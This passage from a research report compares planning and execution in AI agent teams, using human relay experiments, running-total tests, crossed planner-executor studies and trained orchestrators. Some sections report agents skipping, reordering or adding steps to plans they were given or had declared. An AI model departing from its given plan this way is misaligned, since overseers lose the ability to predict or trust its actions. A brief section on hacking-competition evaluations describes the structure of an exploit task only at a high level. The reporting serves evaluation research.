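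Ought, a nonprofit research organization, ran similar experiments with people earlier. It was studying factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex problems by dividing them into small pieces that others can do without knowing the whole. Ought (2018) describes two pieces of software for testing this. Mosaic required participants to divide each question into a tree of smaller questions. Relay imposed no structure, so that the researchers could see how people chose to divide a problem.

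In the relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, each player had ten minutes to work on a math and programming problem before passing the notes and code to someone new. One person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. They averaged only 72 minutes per problem, which means many chains ended too soon. The experiment also lacked a careful comparison with people working alone.

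Players made the most progress when someone had left them a self-contained next step. For example, a player could write a fast test for prime numbers without understanding the problem that required it. Without such a step, reading the notes could take up most of the ten minutes. Some work was hard to separate this way. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end, probably because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program.

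Each relay player had ten minutes to both plan and execute, and nobody was responsible for the whole plan. The results therefore don't show how well people would work as executors for one planner who stayed with the project throughout.

A later experiment separated the roles. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review, make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and divide the argument for the claim into steps backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Judges then saw one step each, and a claim passed only if every step seemed valid. This procedure was right 55% of the time when the claim was shown without an argument, 65% when the argument had one step, and 69% when it had about four.

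These gains are modest, and they depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Other cutoffs lowered the accuracy of the longer arguments to as low as 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so there was no single $p$ for "a human judge".

The errors help show why division is difficult. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was spread across the whole review and would not fit into a short quotation. In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, Ought found that individual steps were still too complex. In eight of the twelve cases where a true claim failed, mistakes by the experts who had built the argument contributed substantially. Those experts often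 divided the argument badly even though they had read the entire one-page review.

### Executors that plan for themselves

The size of a subtask is most naturally measured by how long it would take a person, as in METR's tests. With a limit of one hour, a planner could request a function for the database but not the whole storage layer. Because planners invent their own subtasks, someone would have to estimate the time for each request and reject those that exceed the limit. Testing the same planner with different limits, such as ten minutes, one hour and one day, would show how much its success depends on executors doing some of the planning.

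A time limit doesn't prevent a capable executor from repairing a bad plan. Suppose the planner omits where empty values go in a sorted list. An executor with access to the manual may look up the rule, and the planner then gets credit for instructions it never gave. Executors can also make a good plan worse. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that coding agents given a plan sometimes skip, reorder or add steps, and that some models do so more than others.

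Showing executors only what the planner sends them would stop them from repairing some bad plans. To measure how much they still repair, the tester can give them a deliberately poor plan, such as one subtask for each chapter of the manual. If the project still succeeds 30% of the time, a planner that scores 30% has shown no planning skill. Weaker executors would repair fewer bad plans, but they would also make more of the execution errors that the test is meant to exclude.

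If executors can't ask questions, the planner's instructions have to be complete the first time, a standard most human managers don't meet. *OrchBench* is this strict, because its simulated executors never report a missing input and just produce a worse result. But an executor that is allowed to ask good questions can do part of the planner's work. For example, by asking where empty values should go, it alerts the planner to a rule the planner overlooked.

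A reasonable compromise is to let executors report that an input is missing or that two instructions conflict, but not suggest a fix. Responding well to such reports is a planning skill that matters in practice, and banning them entirely would leave it untested. Running some of the projects without reports would show how much the planner relies on them.

### Scoring a plan when many plans would work

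Scoring a plan by how closely it matches a single reference answer can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely each planner's sequence of executors matched the best sequence known, and how often the planner completed the task. Across all the models, those with closer matches generally completed more tasks, but the relationship was weak among the better planners. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the closest match, at 85%, and completed 29% of the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had a 51% match and completed 31%.

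Revising a plan can make it more useful but less like the model answer. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) had agents plan a task on a website, explore the site and then plan again. The share of steps in their plain-language plans that matched human plans fell from 80% to 65%, but the agents completed significantly more of the subgoals in the revised plans. Scoring the plans by how well they matched the human plans would have given the revised plans a lower score, even though the agents wrote them after learning how the site worked.

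With dependable executors, the final result is a fairer measure, because any workable plan can succeed. It doesn't show which decision caused a failure, though. A training method offers a way to find out. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E3-ORCH*, train a planner while leaving its executors unchanged. They stop a project at a particular decision, generate several alternatives from exactly the same history, and run each one to the end. If $k$ of the $n$ continuations from a decision succeed, its score for performance is

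$$1-\frac{B(k+1,\;2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\;n-k+1)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one that failed in all $n$ continuations. One success in two gives 0.80 and two in four give 0.92, so the same success rate counts for more when it rests on more runs. A decision with no successes gets 0.5.

An assessor could use the same branching to compare planners, giving each one the same half-finished project and the same executors. Plain success rates would probably be enough to score them. The main obstacle is cost, because planning mistakes can take so long to show that every continuation would have to run to the end of the project.

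## How can execution be tested when the plan is supplied?

A tester can also hold planning constant by supplying a plan, meaning a correct division of the work into steps, and scoring how well the agent carries them out. In the simple model, this sets $q$ to 1. If nothing has to be joined at the end, it also sets $r$ to 1, which leaves $p^n$. For the database, the tester would supply a list of components, the rule on empty values and the order for writing to the log, and the agent would only have to build what they describe.

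### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a test that requires almost only execution. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The words serve as the plan because they determine what to look up and when, and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge the task requires.

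The main experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, including in some cases where a one-step test would have shown no difference between them.

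Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, were almost perfect over long runs. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they had to look up the numbers as well as keep the total. A tester therefore can't estimate $p$ for a subtask by separately measuring each skill it needs.

### Errors that cause more errors

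A constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would be enough to give a model even odds of making an error within 15 turns, but the rate rose as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues found this by also scoring each update by itself, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Long conversations might be harder for a model to use, or its earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with prepared ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the prepared answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text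 in the most likely way, since a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Greater size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed almost perfectly at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained planted errors.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models a rising error rate as a straight line. If the rate starts at $\epsilon_0$ and grows by $c$ with each step, the chance of getting $n$ steps right is approximately

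$$e^{-\epsilon_0 n-\frac{1}{2}cn^2}$$

The squared term makes the chance of success fall faster with length than it would at a constant error rate. The extra fall was modest over the lengths the paper measured, which went up to 60 steps.

A wrong value can also persist without any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning. The model had to number the records, and it made no counting errors in 20 runs. In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's counts to a number ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' scoring of single updates would have marked every later count correct, since the model added one each time.

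When a program stated the correct count before every message, the model recovered within two steps. A planner that kept good records could give its executors the same help, so an agent that fails a supplied-plan test when working alone might do well in a team. Other additions to the prompt made performance worse. Irrelevant text before each step made the model's count fail in every run. In eight runs where Serval repeated the rules before each step, the model soon made mistakes recognizing records it had already seen. A careful tester who repeats the plan at every step, to make sure the agent has it, might therefore lower the agent's score.

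### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to reason this way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have this effect. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results because the checks lengthened the conversation and introduced new mistakes. Showing models only the most recent turns helped, but this is safe only when the latest answer contains everything the next step needs.

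Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them lists of words and measured the longest list they could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 2,000. These figures are from 2025, and the models have since had several successors.

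*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a newer test that requires more exact bookkeeping. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint, by following instructions that specified 196 tool calls in a fixed order. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call, where a single wrong digit would ruin the result.

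On one hosting service, 34 of 105 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were correct. That is 62% of finished runs and 20% of all runs, which correspond to per-call accuracies of 99.8% and 99.2% respectively. Counting all runs is somewhat unfair because the researchers aborted some of them during development. But many unfinished runs looped or stopped early, and an agent that abandons a correct plan halfway has failed to execute it. In seven of the long runs, the model skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64 rounds.

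Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with further copies of the model, which did each calculation three times and voted. Most failures still came from the first copy passing on a wrong number, and correcting all the arithmetic didn't fix those runs. This test counts carrying numbers between calls as execution, but in a team, a planner that gave an executor the wrong number would have made a delegation mistake. Keeping better track of numbers could therefore improve a model in both roles.

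The software around the model strongly affected the results. The success rate fell sharply when the model could no longer see its reasoning from earlier turns, and on a second hosting service, 71 of 73 runs gave no answer and the other two gave wrong answers. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the scaffold often limits an agent more than the model does. The value of $p$ therefore describes the model and its scaffold together.

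Much newer models show the same pattern. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. Its scores dropped much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Longer tasks may also be harder to plan, so poor execution may not explain the whole drop.

### The million-step run

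Meyerson and colleagues avoided long conversations by starting a new one for every move of their 20-disk puzzle. Each time, the model received only the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position. The error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, and small models without reasoning were about as accurate as more advanced ones.

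Voting then removed the remaining errors. It had barely helped in the running-total test, where all the votes came from one long conversation containing the model's earlier mistakes, so they probably tended to be wrong together. In the puzzle, every vote started from a clean and correct position. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded rambling answers, because the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to around one in ten once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

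Small steps keep this kind of voting affordable. If each call handles $m$ moves, a vote is useful only when all $m$ are right, so the expected cost of the whole task grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{s\ln(s)}{p^{m}}$$

where $s$ is the total number of moves. For a model that gets 99% of moves right, the full version of this formula implies that giving each call 100 moves would about double the cost of a million-move task. Giving each call 1,000 moves would multiply it by more than 10,000.

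People supplied the decomposition, including the strategy, and an ordinary program passed the results along. Supplying the strategy may not have helped much, since models usually suggest the same one when asked. But the puzzle has a known procedure that makes every step alike, and the database does not, so the run provides no evidence that a model could divide up a project like the database.

### Do long tasks fail because of execution?

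Sinha and colleagues argue that models fail at longer versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution, not because they can't reason. They were responding to a dispute over puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, which models start correctly but get wrong after many moves. A model that starts correctly presumably knows the plan, so its later mistakes look like failures to carry it out.

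For the running total, this conclusion nearly follows from the design, because there is no other way to fail. For real projects, the experiment shows that poor execution can ruin a long task even when the plan is perfect, but not how often the plan is good. In the running-total test, the words are never ambiguous, no separately made parts have to fit together, and nothing the model discovers could make the next word the wrong one to look up. In the database project, all of these things can go wrong. For example, an agent building the storage layer may find that the supplied file layout can't support recovery after a power cut, and following the plan would then be a mistake.

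Poor performance on the running total may not matter much in practice, although Sinha and colleagues say that long real-world tasks require improvement on it. An agent with a command line could write a ten-line program to do the sum. The test is more relevant to values that no program is tracking, such as which of several versions of a file is current.

They also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on the ALFWorld household tasks. But some of the labels they counted were for plans that had become illogical or far too long because of earlier errors. Those are also planning failures, so the effect isn't confined to execution.

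*LongDS-Bench* (2026) offers more support for their view. It sorted models' errors in long data-analysis tasks and found that losing track of earlier work accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of failures by Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model. Coding, planning and subject knowledge accounted for fewer failures. However, the largest group was errors inherited from an earlier wrong result. That label describes how an error spread, and the original mistake could have been a bad plan.

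Extra reasoning seems to help much less when models have to choose a course of action. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models which of several options would turn out best. Accuracy fell as the consequences lay further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models reasoned longest on the hardest choices, but the deciding evidence apparently appeared only later in the work. The comparison with the running-total test is loose because the models and tasks differ. Still, it suggests that a method that greatly improves how models execute a given plan may do little to help them choose one.

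### Agents that depart from the plan

A supplied plan isolates execution only if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* examined this with plans that the agents wrote themselves. Each agent chose one of four kinds:

- A predefined plan stays the same throughout.
- A sequential plan allows the agent to revise the remaining steps as it goes.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers.
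- A search plan consists of several candidate plans, all of which the agent tries before a judge picks the best result.

A general-purpose executor received the plan as text and was free to ignore it. On three of the four benchmarks, the share of runs in which it followed the declared steps in order was usually 22–45%, but it was 12% for one model on software fixes. The executor followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, it followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough because human annotators often disagreed with the automatic check, and they disagreed with each other about as often.

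The study then used matched executors. In these, software built for each kind of plan controls the order of work. The table gives success rates for two of the three models.

| | ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | SWE-bench Verified, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44% | 11% | 38% | 13% |
| Plan with general-purpose executor | 48% | 15% | 36% | 13% |
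| Agent's choice of plan, matched executor | 72% | 56% | 42% | 26% |
| Best single kind of plan, matched executor | 92% | 60% | 44% | 29% |

The rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld therefore required using search plans for every task, whatever the agent would have chosen. Search also gets several attempts per task, but that explains only part of its advantage, since three ordinary runs with the same judge still scored 12 to 38 points lower, depending on the model. Hierarchical plans reached 84% with DeepSeek-V4 without repeated full attempts. But an executor that divides a task among workers also does some planning, so the gain can't all count as better execution.

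Agents that chose a kind of plan for each task did no better than if the same mix of choices had been assigned at random, although showing them examples raised success by up to 16 points. Choosing separately for each task may add little, because on three benchmarks, three retries with the best single kind of plan came within three points of a perfect chooser's success rate.

The study also had a language model grade the plans. The grades hardly predicted success, with correlations of 0.18 at most, so an assessor who graded only the written plans would have learned very little about which runs would succeed. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's plans for the general-purpose executor scored 2.84 out of 3, as high as any other kind of plan, but that executor had the lowest success rate of those given a plan.

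### Partial help in dangerous-capability tests

A tester can also supply only part of a plan and see how much difference it makes. This was useful when agents failed most dangerous-capability tasks, because a score of zero doesn't show how close they came. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, in which players exploit a weakness in a program to find a hidden string. They ran tasks with and without guidance. In guided runs, the agent answered a series of questions leading up to the final one.

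One task involves getting past a login page protected by one-time passwords. The five subtasks are to identify the file containing the account details, the file containing the flaw, the faulty code, the kind of input that exploits it and, finally, the hidden string. In a guided run, GPT-4o got only the second subtask wrong, so it scored four fifths for the subtasks and full marks for the final one.

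Without guidance, the best models of 2024 solved only tasks that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. The hardest task had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours. Those results are now out of date, and later security tests use whole networks, such as the 40 that Singer and colleagues built.

The comparison is still useful because both kinds of run end with the same question, so the difference in success shows how much the agent gains from having the task divided for it. This difference probably overstates the value of the division, though. An agent asked which file contains the flaw learns that the flaw is in one of the files, which it would otherwise have had to discover. Guided agents also get a separate allowance of attempts for each question, so unguided agents need the same total for the comparison to be fair.

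In 2024, Google DeepMind instead counted the expert hints that an agent needed to finish a task, which shows how much the agent lacked. Measuring hints in bits is one way to put them on a common scale. An expert who picks one of eight next steps proposed by the agent supplies three bits, since $\log_2 8=3$. The company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends tests that register gradual improvement, for example by giving credit for milestones within a task, which show how far an agent got alone.

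An assessor could count hints about planning separately from hints about execution, since a single total mixes the two. Telling an agent to write changes to the log before touching the tables makes a planning decision for it, whereas pointing out that its parser mishandles nested brackets does part of the execution. Experts differ in how soon they step in and how much they give away, so the hints would have to be written in advance and released in a fixed order, from vague to specific.

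## When planners and executors are swapped, which one limits the result?

An assessor can use a crossed design, which pairs every planner with every executor, to learn whether a system would gain more from a better planner or a better executor. The same design tests whether one planner's lead over another survives a change of executors. Neither question can be answered by a test with reliable executors or one with a supplied plan. In SwarmBench, ten planners shared a single pool of executors, so it is unknown whether one planner's lead over another would hold with different executors.

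Take Models A and B again, on the project of 50 subtasks. The simple model gives these chances of success:

| | A executes | B executes |
|---|---|---|
| A plans | 0.175 | 0.42 |
| B plans | 0.07 | 0.175 |

An end-to-end test covers only the two pairings in which the same model plans and executes. Those two pairings have equal results, while the results of the two mixed pairings differ by a factor of almost six.

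Having A plan instead of B adds 0.24 to the score when B executes and 0.10 when A executes. The planner effect is the average of the two, 0.17. The executor effect, from having B execute instead of A, is also 0.17 because the two models score the same alone. The interaction is the difference between 0.24 and 0.10, which means that a better planner raises the score more when the executor is good.

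In the simple model, the interaction between planner and executor comes entirely from multiplication. A's planning multiplies the chance of success by 2.4 whoever executes. If that multiplier changes with the executor in a real experiment, the direction of the change can suggest why. The multiplier should be smaller with a strong executor if strong executors repair bad plans, and larger if weak planners can't make use of strong executors.

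Whether the planner or the executor limits the result depends on how large a change in competence each swap makes. Replacing a very poor planner with an excellent one, and a good executor with a slightly better one, would make almost any system look limited by its planner. The fairest comparison makes the same change in both roles, for example by using the same two models in each.

### Four pairings from each of three model families

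*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on 84 office and personal tasks, such as updating a rent payment or posting in the busiest channel of a chat program. The planner could read the state of the accounts and files, but only the executor could change anything. For three of the four model families tested, the results cover all four ways of assigning two models to the two roles. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, with reported errors of roughly 2 to 4.5 points.

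| First model and second model | First in both roles | First plans, second executes | Second plans, first executes | Second in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash | 64.4 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 70.2 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 76.2 |

With the Gemini models, the better planner added 31 points when the executor was strong and 11 when it was weak. The better executor added 24 points under the strong planner and only 4 under the weak one. Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner constrains the whole system and that stronger executors can't make up for it. However, they tried the weak planner with only these two executors. A weak executor also lowered the score substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger planner, reached 69.0% with 2.5 Flash as executor and 48.6% with 2.0 Flash.

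The planner and executor interact more strongly than a multiplicative model predicts. From the other three pairings, that model predicts about 47% for the strong pair, which reached 64%. Perhaps nearly 30% of the tasks were easy enough for any pair, while many of the rest needed both a competent planner and a competent executor.

The planner more clearly limits the result with the GPT-5 models. Using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5-nano as planner added 14 to 22 points, while using it as executor added nothing. Under the nano planner, success was nine points lower with the mini executor than with the nano executor, which could be chance. With the full GPT-5 as planner, success was 68.1% with GPT-5 executing, 69.4% with mini and 72.3% with nano. These tasks apparently require so little of an executor that the smallest model was good enough.

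With the DeepSeek models, neither swap made much difference. So the same tasks and software gave three different answers, depending on the models.

### Reasoning in one role or the other

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that systems like theirs are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited". Their planner directs three executors, which search the web, write code and read files. They used Qwen3 models with 8 or 32 billion parameters as planners and with 1.7, 8 or 32 billion as executors. They also switched step-by-step reasoning on and off in each role.

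That switch gives an unusually fair crossed comparison, because the change is the same in both roles. These are the percentages of GAIA's questions that the system answered correctly with the 8B model in every role:

| | Executors answer directly | Executors reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner answers directly | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| Planner reasons | 23.0 | 24.8 |

On the 165 questions, reasoning in the planner added nine or ten percentage points (15 to 17 more correct answers), while reasoning in the executors added two or three (three to five more correct answers).

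Executor size mattered only when the planner didn't reason. Without reasoning, the 8B planner scored 7.9 with 1.7B executors, 12.7 with 8B and 13.3 with 32B. When it reasoned first, it scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6. One question is worth 0.6 points, so the planner that reasoned got one more question right with 32B executors than with 1.7B ones.

One of the paper's examples helps explain why reasoning made such a difference. Asked what a character says in an online video, the planner without reasoning called a video-analysis tool 15 times, until it ran out of turns. The tool didn't exist, so a better executor could not have made this plan work. With reasoning, the planner noticed that the tool was missing and found the line with a single web search.

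But a larger planner helped much less than this conclusion suggests. Żywot and colleagues call the gain from a 32B planner moderate, and smaller than the gain from letting the 8B planner reason. With reasoning on in both roles, the 32B planner scored 22.4, 21.2 and 23.6 as the executors grew. Under the same conditions, the 8B planner scored 24.8 with 8B executors, six questions more than the 32B planner with the same executors. Each score has a sampling error of about three points, so this is weak evidence that the larger planner was worse, but it gives little reason to think that planner capacity was limiting the system. Their results support the narrower claim that these planners did badly when they acted without reasoning first.

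Even the best version failed three quarters of the questions, and neither larger planners nor larger executors changed that. Something that stayed the same across the swaps, such as the quality of the search tool or the general ability of this model family, may have limited all the scores.

Planners also sometimes do the work themselves. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the reasoning planner stopped calling executors altogether, so their size couldn't affect the result. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its calls fell from 72 to 5. This is less of a problem on GAIA because many answers have to come from the web or an attached file, and removing the web searcher cut the score from 23.0 to 13.3. But each executor there received one short instruction and gave one response. The planner kept nearly all the difficult work, which would make a 1.7B executor look as good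 as a 32B one.

### A separate planner for the same model

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested whether a model does better with a separate planner. A Claude model either worked alone or acted as two agents, a planner and an executor, with the same tools. The 729 tasks involved creating, finding and changing records in three business software systems.

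| | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 with planner | 71.5% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 74.8% | $0.80 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| Opus 4.6 with planner | 79.7% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 78.8% | $1.41 |

The planner added 2.1 points for Sonnet and 0.1 for Opus, the stronger model. Bechard and colleagues suggest that Opus already does the planning internally, so a separate planner mainly compensates for the limits of weaker models. If they are right, planning improves along with models' other abilities, and measuring it separately will matter less as models get stronger.

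The other reading is that the tasks left little for a planner to do. Most take a few requests to one system, and many of the agents' failures were unrelated to dividing up work. On ServiceNow, for example, agents working from the command line failed every task that required acting as another user, because switching users depended on browser cookies that they did not copy. Opus could have had no planning errors left to fix on these tasks and still make many on a longer project.

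The ERPNext results tend to support this second reading. Sonnet gained 6.8 points on ERPNext, where some tasks chain several steps, so that one record depends on details of another created earlier. Of the 24 tasks that Sonnet completed only with the planner, 13 were chained. The net gain implies that it also failed about ten tasks it had completed without the planner. The planner often helped by exploring first. In one case it looked up how the software defined a field and found that the field's label contradicted its internal name. Opus also gained 2.9 points on ERPNext, but it lost 4.1 on GitLab.

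The standard error of each overall score is about 1.5 points, so any of these differences, even Sonnet's overall gain, could be chance. Having Opus plan for Sonnet would be a better test. If Sonnet's weakness is planning, it should do better with Opus's plans than with its own. If the tasks hardly need planning, it should do about the same.

### When a better executor helps more

A planner's contribution can shrink as executors improve simply because fewer failures are left to prevent. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a planner that writes one overall plan at the start, and gave its plans to executors they left unchanged. They also tested MPO, an earlier trained planner. The scores below are averages over simulated science experiments, the ALFWorld household tasks and a simulated shopping site.

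| | Llama-3.1-8B executes | GPT-4.1 executes | GPT-5 executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 39.5 | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Plan from MPO | 55.5 | 79.4 | 85.1 |
| Plan from the new planner | 59.4 | 82.2 | 88.1 |

The new planner added 19.9 points for Llama, 6.7 for GPT-4.1 and 3.6 for GPT-5. Those gains are 33%, 27% and 23% of the points each executor was missing, so the benefit declines far less by this measure than in raw points. In the business tasks, the planner's benefit is small even by this measure, since Opus had 21 points left to gain and gained almost none.

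Swapping the executor made a much bigger difference here. Replacing Llama with GPT-5 added 45 points without a plan and 29 with the new planner's plans. The apparent conflict with Żywot and colleagues may arise because GPT-5 is a far stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B and executors in these tests choose every action themselves. A capable executor can succeed despite a poor plan, so Si and colleagues trained their planner with two executors of different skill and rewarded it only when a plan improved on the executor's result without one.

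Liu and colleagues found a similar imbalance on GAIA. Their trained 7B planner scored 20.5 with 7B executors and 45.7 with GPT-5-mini. Replacing a 3B planner with the 7B one, while the executors stayed at 7B, raised the score only from 15.2 to 20.5. Again the steps are unequal, because GPT-5-mini is a far bigger improvement on a 7B model than a 7B model is on a 3B one. Better software can have a large effect too, as with the matched executors in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*

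On present evidence, neither the planner nor the executor is usually the bottleneck. The main limit tends to look like planning when the subtasks are small and the planner is poor, and like execution when executors have to work out most of the steps.

### Small planners trained to direct stronger models

Training offers a different kind of evidence. If a planner improves while its executors stay frozen, the improvement can't come from better executors.

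In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model to direct a set of tools that included GPT-5, specialist coding and mathematics models, web search and a code interpreter. In training, a run received no reward unless it solved the task. Successful runs received more if they were cheap, quick and matched the user's tool preferences. They also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task so that the planner couldn't just memorize which tool to call.

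The resulting planner scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. On a test of customer-service-style tool use, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps, yet did better than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step.

Some planners probably solved SwarmBench's mathematics themselves, but it is very unlikely that the small planner could have done the same with the exam questions. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, scored at most 3% on a sample of the exam when Żywot and colleagues tested it without tools. However, the planner could also run searches and code directly, so it wasn't only a planner. A single exam question may also involve little division of work, with much of the skill lying in knowing which model to ask and which answer to trust.

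Even so, strong models don't necessarily choose executors well. When Su and colleagues only prompted GPT-5 to direct the tools, it sent a disproportionate share of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of cost. An assessor who tested only how well GPT-5 answers questions would not have discovered how often it delegates to GPT-5-mini.

Several systems from 2026 extend the approach. *Maestro* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised its planner's average accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%, while the available expert models and skills stayed the same. When the planner made 16 attempts at each task, at least one succeeded 84.9% of the time. The available models could therefore solve about half of the tasks that a single attempt missed, though some of that gain comes from giving the executors more chances to succeed by luck. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a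 trained 7B planner writes a specification for the team and chooses among three sizes of worker. The smallest worker starts from the same model as the planner.

Two other systems do more to keep the planner from doing the executors' work, which would make them useful examples to follow in designing a test. The planner in *AOrchestra* (2026) can only delegate or finish. *DynaFlow* (2026) trains its planner only on demonstrations that reached the right answer and in which the executors did the substantive solving.

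Liu and colleagues' planner is the best evidence that planning skill carries over to new executors. It was trained only with 7B executors. When later paired with GPT-5-mini as its executor, it scored 45.7 on GAIA, whereas GPT-5-mini using the tools by itself scored 29.1. The planner had therefore learned more than how to manage 7B models.

A developer, or anyone with an open model and enough computing power, could therefore improve a system's planning without changing the models that carry out most of the work. A score for GPT-5-mini alone would not have predicted what it could do under a planner much smaller than the leading models.

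### From short tasks to projects of weeks

The tasks in these experiments are much smaller than building a database. With a reasoning 8B planner, Żywot and colleagues' system made about one tool call per question and took 8.5 seconds on average. The business tasks were longer, but an agent working alone needed only about 9 to 15 tool calls.

Testing only on short tasks can even lead evaluators to the wrong conclusion about which role limits the result. Suppose that A and B keep planning scores of 0.48 and 0.20 at every project length. Swapping in the better planner then always multiplies the chance of success by 2.4. Swapping in the better executor multiplies it by 1.05 on a project of three subtasks, by 2.4 on one of 50 and by 33 on one of 200. The two models would therefore look limited by planning on a short benchmark but by execution on a long project.

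That reversal depends on planning getting no harder as projects grow. If each extra subtask adds another chance to plan badly, as in the version where A and B had equal scores at every length, the planner's advantage grows as fast as the executor's. We can't tell from these benchmarks which assumption is closer to the truth, because that would require tasks of very different lengths.

Long projects also require kinds of planning that these tasks barely test. A GAIA question ends in one short answer, so no separately built parts have to fit together, as with the running total. The measured planner effects therefore come mostly from choosing tools, ordering a few steps and wording instructions, and a model that does all of these well might still divide a database badly.

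The short tasks do show that planning can vary while execution stays the same, and that the difference can be large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, the system completed about a third or about two thirds of its tasks, depending on the planner.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, has tried combinations of planner and worker models on much longer projects. A full crossed experiment at that scale would be expensive. For two models as different as A and B, it would need 40 projects in each of the four pairings, or 160 in all, to have about an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of each role. Having the same chance of detecting the interaction between the roles would take about 230 projects per pairing, or more than 900 in all.

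## Can planner-worker teams finish projects beyond a single agent's reach?

In March 2026, Cotra argued that teams of agents might finish projects far beyond any one agent's time horizon, because longer projects tend to be easier to divide. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and several people couldn't usefully share it because each action depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game takes about a day, and its parts keep affecting each other. But several people can share a month-long project fairly easily, and a project with years of work nearly always needs a team.

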